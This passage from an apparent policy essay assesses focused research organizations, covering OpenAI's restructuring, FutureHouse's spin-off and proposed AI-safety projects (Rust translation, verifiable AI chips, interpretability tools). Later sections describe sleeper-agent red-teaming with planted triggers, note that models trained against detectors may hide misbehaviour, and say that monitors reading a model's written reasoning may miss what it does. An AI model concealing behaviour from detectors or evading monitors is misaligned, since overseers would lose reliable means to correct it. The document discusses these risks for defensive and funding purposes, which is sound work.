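A dozen funded projects would not be enough either. Suppose after ten years somebody has closed six of the 12 gaps in the funded group and two of the 12 in the rejected group. Even if the funding made no difference, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 19% of the time. With three times as many projects and the same proportions, that probability would fall below 1%. Convergent, ARIA and government programmes such as NSF X-Labs would therefore need to pool their results. IFP's *Science Agencies Need Metascience Units* (2026) recommends studying X-Labs carefully before expanding the programme, and notes that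 outside researchers can rarely get data on losing applications. Funders could solve this by asking applicants for permission to share their data when they apply.

This evaluation would show whether funding an FRO helps close a gap, but not whether an FRO does so better than a university team or a contract firm with the same money. To learn that, a funder would have to pay different kinds of organization to work on similar problems. Until a funder does, Strange Loop Canon's *On Minotaurs And Free Science* raises a fair question about whether hybrids such as FROs have found an empty niche or will lose out to the institutions they combine.

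### OpenAI as an accidental FRO

If an FRO builds an important tool, a company may take over the people and technology that donors paid for. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, is the obvious warning, but one of the best-known comparisons between it and FROs presents it as a success.

Hammond makes this comparison in an essay published by FAI and included in ChinaTalk's *OpenAI: How Do They Do It?* (2023). He argues that grant agencies reward new ideas, whereas OpenAI succeeded mainly by making existing ones work at a much larger scale. He says no agency would have funded a $1 billion proposal to train a very large neural network with no major theoretical advance in view. OpenAI started in 2015 with about that much in backing. It tried robotics and other projects that led nowhere, then committed to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, after researchers published it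 in 2017.

Hammond calls OpenAI "an accidental example" of an FRO because it had a mission, a large budget and a dedicated team free to change its methods. He concludes that the government should fund more FROs. He mentions that OpenAI had adopted a profit-making structure, but does not treat this as a problem.

OpenAI's nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to help it expand, according to OpenAI's account of its structure, preserved on Longterm Wiki. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. Aprill argues in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the foundation still qualifies as a public charity. But a nonprofit can keep its legal status while a company sells what the nonprofit developed. Michael Dorff, a law scholar at UCLA, told Obsolete for *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its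 Nonprofit Roots* that finding charitable uses for the technology should have no bearing on whether the nonprofit may abandon its mission.

The change has made donors warier of other nonprofits. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) reports that when Stella Biderman raises money for EleutherAI, a nonprofit that develops open-source AI models, foundations ask how they can know she won't "pull an OpenAI". Someone involved in launching Mozilla.ai draws a lesson closer to Hammond's in Fast Company Middle East, writing that OpenAI's nonprofit governance failed but the world still badly needs the kind of institution OpenAI set out to be.

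The comparison with FROs is sound in one important respect. A nonprofit can develop something that turns out to be worth far more to investors than to donors, and its leaders can then raise much larger sums from a company, even if they hadn't planned to. In 2019 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer that OpenAI had no idea how it might one day earn revenue. Forest's founders likewise began with a nonprofit and moved to a company with $252 million.

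In other respects OpenAI was not much like an FRO. Its goal was artificial general intelligence, which has no agreed test of completion and no obvious limit on cost. An FRO has a finite job, so it has less need to keep raising money. A company also can't take back software or data the team has already released. Convergent, the parent organization, can refuse to transfer an FRO's inventions, although it can't stop the scientists from leaving.

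FutureHouse may be a better comparison, since one of the FRO's inventors runs it. In November 2025, Rodriques and White launched Edison Scientific, a company to sell the research agents that FutureHouse had developed (*Announcing Edison Scientific*, 2025). Demand had grown faster than the nonprofit could handle, and executives at six of the ten largest drug companies had asked about the technology. Rodriques and White argued that donations should pay for research that nobody else would fund, and that investors should pay for customer support and billing.

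This is a sensible division of costs, but it creates a conflict of interest. Part of FutureHouse's staff moved to the company, and Rodriques and White would run both organizations for the time being. They promised strict controls against self-dealing and a generous free service for scientists. The promise of free service is useful, but the company could later reduce the service. Published code is safer because laboratories could keep using it regardless.

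American law generally requires a charity to get fair value when it transfers property to a company. This rule protects the charity's money more than it protects researchers' access to the tool. Donors who want lasting access could require an FRO to release its code, data and designs at each milestone. They could also require that directors with no stake in the company approve any deal with the founders. Some investors would then offer less for the technology, so donors would have to decide whether open access is worth a smaller or later commercial product.

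## Proposals and first projects for AI safety

In September 2026 the recruiter EQL Tech advertised for a partner at Convergent to create projects in AI resilience, Convergent's term for society's ability to benefit from AI while withstanding its risks. The job paid up to $350,000 a year (*AI Resilience Partner*, 2026). Others had already proposed FROs to secure open-source software and to build hardware that could prove how a company had used its AI chips.

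| Project | Intended product | Money and time | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent's AI resilience portfolio | Several FROs and similar projects | To be decided | Recruiting a leader |
| Atlas Computing's founder programme | Teams with plans for securing AI systems | Six months to two years of planning, then a grant of about $10 million | Recruiting its first founders |
| Specification tools | Software that helps people state exactly what a program should do | – | Atlas's founder is designing an FRO with Convergent |
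| The Great Refactor | Safer versions of widely used open-source code | About $100 million over five years | Written proposal |
| Hardware verification | A device that proves how an AI chip is used | About $30 million over three years | Written proposal; a British team pitched a related FRO in December 2025 |

### Convergent's plans

Convergent Research's *AI Partner* describes a role with wide freedom to choose subjects. Suggested subjects include sensors that can detect any pathogen, better protective equipment, software that engineers can prove secure, and ways to keep public information reliable when AI generates much of it. It also mentions independent evaluation of AI, governance of computing power, and economic models of the transition to an AI-based economy.

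Most of these projects would protect people without changing the AI itself. Better masks and faster treatments would limit the damage from an engineered virus, whether a terrorist designed it with a chatbot's help or an AI system released it on its own. These defences would be useful even if alignment research failed. However, each covers only one kind of harm, and a very capable AI system might find a way to cause harm that nobody had prepared for. Resilience projects would therefore work better alongside alignment research than in place of it.

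Convergent does not list interpretability or alignment by name, although independent evaluation could draw on both and the partner may add subjects. A year earlier, Marblestone and Gamick had included the control of AI systems among Convergent's interests. Convergent now describes the field as "much bigger than model safety alone", which suggests that the partner will have to divide time between tools for examining models and other work, such as masks and economic models.

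Within six months the partner should have written a case for the portfolio, mapped the field, and helped at least one founding team turn an early concept into a plan that donors could fund. Launching an FRO takes longer; the British round took more than a year from the call for proposals to the launch of the two winners. At that pace, an FRO proposed as a new idea in early 2027 would launch in 2028, though a team that already had a plan could be faster.

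Some of Convergent Research's donors also fund AI safety work. It lists the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters, but doesn't say which projects each one paid for. The OpenAI Foundation would be an awkward donor for an FRO that evaluated AI models, because it has a stake in OpenAI. Such an FRO would need rules to stop donors from influencing which models it tested or what it published.

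### Atlas Computing and its founders

Evan Miyazono's nonprofit, Atlas Computing, looks for AI risks that no existing organization is tackling. It started in October 2023 to support ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which seeks mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave. When Atlas Computing announced itself, it had two employees and had raised nearly $1 million, mostly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the technology company Protocol Labs.

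In the summer of 2025 Miyazono told Atlas Computing's supporters that two of his projects, on formal verification and on hardware for governing AI, made more sense at the scale of an FRO. He had become a research fellow at Convergent and planned to continue much of that work there. Atlas would focus on listing neglected problems and helping specialists start on them, whatever kind of organization the solution needed.

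In November 2025, Miyazono shared a public list of organizations he thought somebody should create (*Atlas Computing updates*). By February 2026, according to his next update, Atlas had listed about 20 challenges in cybersecurity alone and was raising money to act on them. It also wanted to hire three to seven "field strategists", who would study a problem, work out what kind of organization could solve it and recruit a founder (Atlas Computing's *Field Strategist*).

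Atlas Computing's founder programme gives people with the right expertise six months to two years to turn a rough idea into a plan. *Incubated Founder* describes the intended result as a founding team, expert advisers, milestones and an initial grant of around $10 million from a funder such as Coefficient Giving. Atlas does not guarantee the grant, but promises to help founders find another job if no suitable project emerges.

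The first group will work on securing AI infrastructure. One problem is the theft of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copies them has the whole model and can train away its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. Another is tampering, in which an attacker corrupts the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. Atlas also wants ways to prove that a data centre is, for example, running finished models or doing alignment research rather than training a new model. Such proof could make it possible to enforce an agreement to slow down training.

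Before a founder finishes, Atlas requires experts to agree that the plan is plausible and decision-makers to say that the finished work would change what they do. The second requirement addresses a common problem, which is that people who build research tools often don't consult the intended users until the tool exists. But a security chief can easily say that a future product would be useful, so a promise to test an early version would be better evidence.

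A $10 million grant is half the smallest standard FRO budget. At $350,000 per person per year, it would pay for ten people for a little under three years. That could be enough for a security standard or a prototype, but a team developing new hardware would probably need a second grant soon afterwards.

### Stating what software should do

Miyazono's most developed idea for an FRO concerns formal specifications. Atlas Computing's *Sourcing owners for neglected AI risks* explains why he thinks they matter for security. With formal verification, engineers could prove that a new version of a program is secure without finding the flaws in the old one. A common alternative proposal is to use one AI model to find flaws in software and another to repair them, but the first model would be a powerful weapon if attackers obtained it.

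This proves only that software meets its specification, which may itself be wrong, so Atlas's description of it as proving that software has no bugs is too strong. Miyazono is therefore designing an FRO with Convergent to build tools that generate and validate specifications. Schmidt Sciences has already funded Atlas to develop an AI tool for this purpose with Daniel Windham, its software lead (Schmidt Sciences' *Evan Miyazono*).

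One way to validate a specification is to look for bad programs that satisfy it, such as a sorting program that always returns an empty list, and show them to the programmer. This would become more valuable as AI writes more code than people can read, because people could check a short specification and leave a computer to prove that the code meets it. But a tool can show only the kinds of failure it is designed to look for, and a specification for a bank or a power station can go wrong in many more ways than one for sorting a list.

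Part of the groundwork exists. Alexandre Rademaker, a researcher at Atlas, is technical lead of CSLib, which is translating the main ideas of an undergraduate computer science degree into Lean. Programmers could then prove things about algorithms using definitions that others have already checked. By February 2026, Rademaker had also started a project to formalize Amazon's library for calculating with very large numbers, which are essential to much of modern cryptography.

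An FRO would not be the only organization in this field. Jason Gross ran experiments for Atlas that suggested current AI was good enough to make real progress, and then left to start Theorem Labs. The OpenAI Foundation has advertised for a director for a programme in formal methods, the techniques for proving things about software and hardware (OpenAI Foundation's *Program Director, Formal Methods*). Both suggest that the technology is promising, but they also make it harder to argue that only an FRO would build the tools. The strongest remaining argument for an FRO is that a shared specification language or library is worth more if no single company owns it.

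### The Great Refactor

Some flaws are so common that engineers can remove them without writing a separate specification for each program. Programs in the older languages C and C++ can read or write the wrong part of a computer's memory. The Heartbleed bug, for example, let an attacker ask a server to repeat a short message but claim the message was much longer. The server sent back the message along with whatever lay next to it in memory, which could include passwords. Rust, a newer language, prevents most such errors by refusing to compile the program or stopping it when it tries to go out of bounds.

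In Institute for Progress' *The Great Refactor* (2025), Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry propose an FRO that would use AI to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into Rust before 2030. They cite an estimate that memory errors cause about 70% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. Attackers can use AI to find and exploit these errors faster, so removing them would reduce the harm AI can do, but it would not make any AI model better behaved.

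The team would first choose libraries that a lot of software depends on but few people maintain. AI would translate each library, and the team would use tests, automated searches for differences in behavior, and expert review to check that the new version did the same thing as the old one. The team would then help the library's maintainers and users switch. Bradley and Sastry expect this to need "surprisingly little" basic research, because it relies on AI models that others will improve anyway.

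Bradley and Sastry put the cost at about $100 million over five years, twice the largest standard FRO budget. At $350,000 per person per year, this would pay for 57 people, almost double the usual maximum of 30. The government would provide $50 million to $75 million, and companies such as Google and Microsoft would provide most of the rest. They considered a DARPA project and a team inside government but preferred an FRO, because it could attract talent more easily, take private money and change direction as AI improved.

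They estimate that the project would save about $2 billion. They assume that a vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix, that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, and that each exploited one costs $4.8 million. They do not state how many vulnerabilities they expect to find, but their total implies about 100,000, or one per thousand lines:

100,000 × 70% × ($3,000 + 0.5% × $4.8 million) = $1.89 billion

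Nearly nine tenths of this comes from preventing about 350 successful attacks. If the code had only a tenth as many vulnerabilities as estimated, the saving would still be $189 million, almost twice the cost. If only half the users also switched to the new libraries, the saving would fall to about $95 million, slightly less than the cost. The project could therefore be worthwhile even if the number of vulnerabilities were greatly overestimated, but its value depends heavily on getting people to use the new code.

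Adoption could be difficult. Many organizations are slow to install updates, and volunteers who have maintained a C library for twenty years may not know Rust or want to learn it. A translation can also be correct but hard for people to work with, like Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Such a library would be safer at release but might become dangerous later if nobody could repair it.

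Attackers would also turn to other weaknesses. Bradley and Sastry use the 2021 Log4j vulnerability to show how much depends on small teams of volunteers, but they acknowledge in a note that it was not a memory error. The library was written in Java, which already prevents most memory errors, so translating it into Rust would not by itself have removed the flaw.

The US government's *TRACTOR* programme, run by DARPA, already aims to translate C into Rust automatically, with the quality and style of a skilled programmer. Bradley and Sastry want to apply the best available methods, including DARPA's, to real libraries and get people to use the results. Keeping this work separate from DARPA's is reasonable, since DARPA is paying for research and few researchers would want to spend years persuading maintainers to switch. IEEE Spectrum's *AI Code Transforms C to Rust for Safer Software* lists finding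 the $100 million among the main challenges for Bradley and Sastry's project.

The Institute for Progress published the proposal in a collection called The Launch Sequence and appealed for people to build the projects in it. The collection also contains a proposal for an FRO that would work on AI chips.

### Chips that can prove how they are used

AI developers often can't prove what they say about their models. If a company says it trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing power, outsiders have to trust it or inspect its most valuable secrets. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple compare this to selling used cars before odometers existed. Buyers couldn't tell how far a car had been driven, so they were reluctant to pay for a good one.

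Their solution is a second processor that would sit beside the AI chip and report on what it does. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe the design, which they want to make fully open source. A check on the amount of computing used in training would work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip and the second processor, called a guarantee processor, in an enclosure that can detect tampering.
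2. The guarantee processor connects to the path along which data enters and leaves the AI chip. It can therefore measure the chip's work without trusting the rest of the computer.
3. It produces a statement, for example that the training stayed below the agreed limit, and signs it with a secret key stored in the device.
4. A regulator or customer checks the signature without seeing the model or the training data.
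5. If somebody opens the enclosure, the device erases its secrets and disables the chip.

The same equipment could confirm which country a chip is in, protect a model's weights from theft, or show that a model passed a safety test. It could also enforce rules, for example by stopping a training run that exceeds a limit without a licence. Software alone could in theory provide some of these proofs, using cryptographic methods that reveal only that a statement is true. Ammann and Dalrymple say that these methods still require far too much computation to be used for AI.

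They recommend a three-year programme costing around $30 million, run either as an FRO or in the style of DARPA. That budget is well within the usual range for an FRO and would pay for about 28 people. DARPA's method would let several teams try competing designs, while an FRO would probably be faster and better coordinated. Both would aim for a prototype that works in realistic conditions, which chip companies would then have to develop into a product.

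ARIA commissioned the reports on the design, including *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), which discusses how countries could use the technology in international agreements. It also paid for the British residency, whose hardware team was due to pitch its plan, titled "Hardware for trustworthy AI", at the National Theatre in London in December 2025 (Convergent Research, *UK FRO Residency Symposium*). The team's project was not one of the two FROs that ARIA announced in April 2026, but the team could still find another donor.

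Funding for this research is also available without an FRO. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offers at least $2 million in grants for work on verifying how people use AI chips. Ammann and Dalrymple warn that scattered academic grants would produce slow progress with little relevance to the most advanced chips. They are probably right about a complete device, because its parts must work together. Separate grants may be enough to develop one part, such as a method for confirming a chip's location, and could help show whether the full device is practical.

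The prototype would be useful only if chip companies adopted it. They would have to give up some space and performance and let an outside design control part of their product. They may refuse unless their customers or governments insist. Ammann and Dalrymple want to involve the manufacturers from the start and push for agreement on common standards. This would help, but a $30 million nonprofit has little power over such large companies.

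Timing is also a problem. Ammann and Dalrymple expect the data centres of the next few years to contain most of the AI hardware that will matter. A three-year project that began in early 2027 would deliver its prototype in 2030, and manufacturers would then need more time to design and produce new chips. Companies will have installed a great deal of AI hardware by then, and the new devices could not report on what those chips were doing.

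The power to update the device would also need careful control. Ammann and Dalrymple want it to accept new rules after installation, because the risks and the laws will change. Whoever can sign an update may therefore control what other people's chips are allowed to do. An open design lets experts look for hidden flaws, but who should have this power would still have to be decided. A country that bought the chips might reasonably fear that a foreign government could switch them off, and that fear alone could prevent the international agreements the technology is supposed to support.

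### Evaluation and alignment

None of the projects so far would let researchers look inside a model to find out why it behaves as it does. The hardware could help outside evaluators with a related problem, since they may not know whether the model they tested is the one the company later released. A signed record could link the test result to the exact model, but it would not show that the test was a good one.

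Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, is trying to increase demand for such evaluations. In January 2026 he launched AVERI, a nonprofit that argues for independent audits of the most advanced AI models (Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026)). AVERI aims to change how companies and governments behave rather than to finish one tool. If it succeeds, auditors will need shared tests that companies can't easily prepare for and secure ways to examine models.

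Miyazono has proposed a project closer to alignment itself, on sleeper agents, which are AI models that behave normally until something, such as a particular phrase or date, triggers harmful behaviour. According to the summary of his plan in Institute for Progress' *Evan Miyazono*, the US Department of Defense would lead a "red- and blue-teaming effort". The red team, which plays the attacker, could plant hidden behaviour in a model, and the blue team, which plays the defender, would try to find it.

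The models left over from such an exercise could help interpretability researchers test their tools. Nobody knows whether a tool is right when it finds no hidden goals in an ordinary model, but researchers can count how often each tool finds a flaw that the red team planted. A military programme might keep its best examples secret, though, so researchers elsewhere might have to make their own. Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than those that arise by accident in training, so a tool that finds planted flaws could still miss accidental ones.

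Resolution, a new nonprofit formerly called Sequent, plans to work directly on alignment. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* describes an attempt to prove asymptotic guarantees, which are statements about what a system approaches as some quantity, such as the amount of training, grows without limit. The proofs would rest on assumptions about the training process, and Resolution's researchers would try to make real training match those assumptions as closely as possible. They accept that the theorems may never apply exactly.

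Resolution wants to be a large organization so that its researchers can share what they learn. Unlike an FRO, it would explore many approaches in parallel, because its founders do not know of any single approach that is very likely to succeed. Committing a whole team to one product for five years, as an FRO does, could waste most of the money. Resolution's researchers might still find a tool that several approaches need, and that tool would be easier to hand to a separate team.

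### Learning from the brain

Some neuroscientists hope to make AI safer by studying brains. People cope fairly well with unfamiliar situations and often cooperate, and these researchers hope AI systems could do the same if engineers understood how brains manage it. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 road map by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, including Marblestone and E11 Bio's Andrew Payne, suggests trying to infer what the brain's learning process rewards, training AI partly on recordings of brain activity, and using neuroscientists' methods to study the insides of AI models.

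The analogy has a weakness, since people also deceive one another and seek power. An AI system that faithfully copied the human brain could copy these habits too. Researchers would have to understand which circuits produce cooperation and which produce its opposite. That requires much more than a wiring map, which shows which neurons connect but not, by itself, what they are doing or what the animal is trying to achieve.

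The work may also come too late to influence the AI systems that matter most. Even on Payne's 2024 schedule, E11 would finish mapping a whole mouse brain only at the end of 2029. A human brain is roughly 2,400 times larger, so if the volume E11 could map kept growing tenfold each year, it could map a human brain around mid-2033. PRISM also depends on injecting viruses into a living brain, so mapping a whole human brain would probably require a different way to label neurons. Scientists would then have to interpret the map and persuade AI companies to build systems differently.

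Some parts of the plan don't require a complete map of the human brain. Mice also have social instincts, and a map of the much smaller brain regions that control those instincts could suggest how a brain makes an animal care about others. Researchers could apply neuroscientists' methods to AI models even sooner. With a model's weights, they can record the activity of every artificial neuron and repeat an experiment as often as they like, which nobody can do with a living brain.

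## Whether the model fits interpretability and alignment tools

An FRO works best when its founders can define the product in advance, many people will use it for years, and nobody else is about to build it. Lean met the first two conditions when its FRO began, because its kernel could already check whether each proof was valid and thousands of people used Lean. Tools for examining AI models are harder to plan. The methods change quickly, and the companies that make the most advanced models control access to them and have their own reasons to build such tools.

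### Agreeing on a goal

A neural network contains simple units called neurons, which respond with varying strength to what the model is processing. It is hard to explain a model by finding out what each neuron responds to, because one neuron can respond to unrelated things. In the early image model InceptionV1, for example, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that a network with too few neurons for its concepts represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons, which they call superposition. They therefore trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and studied that model instead of the individual neurons.

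In October 2026 Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this detour was mostly unnecessary. Cammarata blames the confusion on flaws in InceptionV1's design and on weak tools. With later design improvements, but no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the model's last layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the general claim a working hypothesis. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported that it drew praise and scepticism from AI researchers.

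Tests of the idea have given mixed results. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared single neurons with trained tools on the same safety tasks. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but about as good as trained methods at steering models' behaviour. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

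Other researchers, such as those at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, are looking instead for formal explanations of how networks produce their behaviour. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to understand models completely by breaking them into parts. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has shifted towards work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. An FRO that had promised in 2024 to explain a whole model would now have a goal that one of the field's leading teams no longer puts first.

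The best reply is to define the goal by what the tool lets people do. Researchers who disagree about explanations can still agree on whether a tool found a behaviour planted in a model. Longterm Wiki reports that teams at Anthropic found planted misalignment in three of four trials with the help of interpretability tools. An FRO could promise, for instance, to find 80% of the planted behaviours in 50 unfamiliar models while raising few false alarms on clean ones.

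A tool might pass such a test through a shortcut that reveals little about how the model works. FAS's *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* suggests that the government could develop standard measures of interpretability but says it may be too early to do so. An FRO that builds a detector or a set of test models can still use a narrow test to tell when it has finished, but one that promises to understand how a model works cannot.

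### How long a tool lasts

In January 2025 Goodfire released sparse autoencoders for two of Meta's Llama models. Each autoencoder is trained to describe one model, so every new model needs its own. According to Longterm Wiki, Google DeepMind moved away from sparse autoencoders in March 2025, two months after Goodfire's release. An FRO set up in 2024 to make sparse autoencoders for every major model could have met all its milestones and still ended up with a product that many researchers no longer wanted.

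Newer methods can become outdated even faster. In 2026 Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) had described an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. It revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning better than the original or another improvement, the R-lens.

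But the new lens has the same mathematical form as the J-lens, so software built around the J-lens can use it instead. This is a good reason to build the parts that stay the same when the method changes, such as software for recording a model's internal activity and procedures for making test models. Language models still use the transformer design from 2017, so software that works with transformers in general could plausibly last ten years, whereas a description of one model will probably be out of date in two years.

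An FRO's term lasts several years, so if it waits until the end to release a polished tool, the method may be obsolete before anyone uses it. It would do better to release a rough version within a year and let users decide what to keep.

### Weights and computing power

Anyone can download an open-weight model and study it. Cammarata reports being able to understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, or weights. In *Import AI 461*, Clark describes a trillion-parameter Chinese model that runs on a single server with eight AI chips. An FRO could easily afford such a server.

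Some research also needs the training data. The nonprofit Ai2 publishes its models along with the data and software from the later stages of their training. Goodfire used these to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and to test ways of correcting it, which it could not have done with only the weights.

The most advanced models are the hardest to study because their developers keep the weights private, and new problems may appear in these models first. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who monitor only what such a model writes may miss more of what it is doing. A tool for reading its internal activity would be more valuable, but an outside team could not check whether a tool built on weaker models worked on this one.

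Companies have begun to give some outsiders internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, and the company can require them to remove some sensitive findings before publication, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work inside the company: METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce.

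Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, details the terms of its access in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The pilot gives it six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether they can see anything more, and may ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, but it will give the full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

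These terms may suit an audit, but not a team building a public tool. Six weeks is too short to develop one, and the team could not publish evidence that the tool worked on the newest models. Access may also get more expensive. The alignment nonprofit Resolution expects that companies may refuse to share their best models with outside groups that have not invested heavily in security.

An FRO could avoid much of this problem by developing its tool on open models and publishing it, so that a company's staff or embedded evaluators could run it on private ones. Transluce's agreement already lets it use some of its own tools on OpenAI's models. The FRO would depend on other people to report how well the tool worked, but it would not need the weights.

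### Who already supplies these tools

| Supplier | What it provides | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's interpretability team | Research, and the code and a demonstration of the J++ lens | Anyone, but Claude's weights stay private |
| OpenAI | Temporary access to selected models and records | Four chosen organizations |
| Goodfire | Research and sparse autoencoders; a platform for examining models | Anyone can use the published work; companies such as OpenAI use the platform |
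| Transluce | Reports, investigations, and tools such as Docent, which analyses what AI agents did | The public and other researchers |
| Resolution | Alignment research, after a check for possible misuse | Anyone, under its publication plan |
| UK AI Security Institute | Grants, sometimes with computing power | Researchers worldwide |
| Ai2 | Models with their training data and software | Anyone |

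The main reason to doubt that interpretability needs FROs is that investors and customers will evidently pay for tools that explain a model's mistakes. Goodfire raised $150 million in 2026, according to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times while staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches.

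But a company's needs only partly match the public's. Goodfire's main task inside OpenAI is to help monitor and debug training, and its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire does give some useful things away. For example, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) includes an atlas of neurons that anyone can explore. But the company has little reason to maintain a free tool for years if its customers have stopped using it.

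Transluce is closer to an FRO, since it is a nonprofit that builds open tools. It also investigates incidents and evaluates models, so it has to divide its staff between this work and its tools. Resolution has far more money than any FRO. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs, which together are more than three times the largest standard FRO budget. Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years and will let its research directors choose what they work on.

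Resolution could therefore be a customer or even a funder for an FRO. It plans to share some of its automation tools with other groups where security allows, and to spend part of a small grants budget on the shared infrastructure it relies on. Its funding also shows how quickly money for alignment has grown. Timaeus, one of the groups that formed Resolution, had raised about $600,000 in 2023, according to *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026). Coefficient Giving confirmed the $160 million for Resolution six weeks after the first conversation about it.

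Government grants are much smaller. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million and typically gives each project £50,000 to £1 million, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced a $7.5 million contribution to the fund. At $300,000 a year, the largest of these grants would pay for one person's work for about four and a half years. Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group Interpretability Work* describes a $737,000 grant that had to cover two years of research, course materials and mentoring.

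None of this money is meant for a team of 20 that maintains one shared tool, which is some evidence of the middle gap that FROs are supposed to fill. But donors who can approve $160 million in six weeks could fill that gap quickly if someone brought them a good plan.

The best argument for an independent nonprofit is neutrality. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building capacity to evaluate AI (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). But Anthropic will pay the firm that evaluates it. Stanciuc, in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), points out that Anthropic considers pooled or government funding better. Even well-funded evaluators would be more credible if they used tests that neither they nor the company they evaluate controlled. Lean's independence is valuable for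 the same reason.

### Could the tools speed up AI?

A tool that shows why a model fails can also help its developer make it more capable. Goodfire has developed a method that rewards a model during training using probes, simple programs that read signals inside the model. A developer could use this method to make a model more honest, but could also use it to reward signals linked to programming skill. Another risk is that a model trained against a detector may learn to hide the signal while continuing to misbehave, which would falsely reassure anyone relying on the detector.

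However, AI companies already have their own interpretability researchers and put most of their effort into capabilities. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of the large AI companies it compares. A public tool from a team of 20 would probably add little to the work of the other 95%, but it could help outside auditors a great deal.

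Whether an alignment tool also helps train better models depends on the tool. A set of test models with secret answers is useful for checking detectors but not much use for training a better model, while a general method for changing what a model learns is useful for both. Resolution plans to check its work for possible misuse before publishing. An FRO would need a similar rule before it accepted money, because Convergent expects its FROs to share what they make.

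### What $30 million buys

Employing twenty people at $300,000 a year each for five years would cost $30 million, leaving nothing in a typical FRO budget for computing. Those salaries would not be extravagant, because an FRO would be recruiting from the same small group of people as Resolution and the leading AI companies. Resolution says it pays well above the usual nonprofit rates but will not match the equity those companies offer.

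If the FRO raised $50 million, the top of the standard range, it could spend $4 million a year on computing. At an assumed price of $3 an hour per AI chip, that would rent about 150 chips year-round. With eight chips per copy, the team could run 18 or 19 copies of a trillion-parameter model. This is plenty for studying existing models and making small changes to them, but far too little for training a leading model from scratch.

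Whether the tool is worth the money depends heavily on how long people use it. In the earlier example, a $30 million tool that saved $20,000 per use needed 6,000 uses to break even, assuming a 50% chance that it worked and a 50% chance that nobody else would build it.

| | Useful for two years | Useful for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Sure to work, and nobody else would build it | 750 uses a year | 150 uses a year |
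| An even chance of each | 3,000 uses a year | 600 uses a year |

Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that 100 to 200 people work full time on taking models apart to understand them. At 3,000 uses a year, the two-year tool would have to save them $60 million a year. That is the full cost of 200 researchers at $300,000 each, so the tool could pay for itself only by replacing the entire group's work. The ten-year tool would need to save $12 million a year, which is still a large share (20% to 40%) of what these researchers cost. Employing three people to maintain it for the ten years would raise the target from 600 uses a year to 690.

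The example leaves out companies, evaluators and researchers in other parts of alignment, who could add many more uses. It also counts only money saved on research. Helping somebody catch a dangerous model before its release could be worth more than all the tool's other uses. But this argument applies to almost any safety project, so it does not help a donor decide between an FRO and a grant to Transluce. If two tools might catch the same model, the one that lasts longer is still the better choice.

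### When AI agents write the software

FROs were partly a response to a shortage of engineers, which AI agents are now easing. Claude completed its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. A professor with two students and a good AI agent can now build software that would once have needed a professional team.

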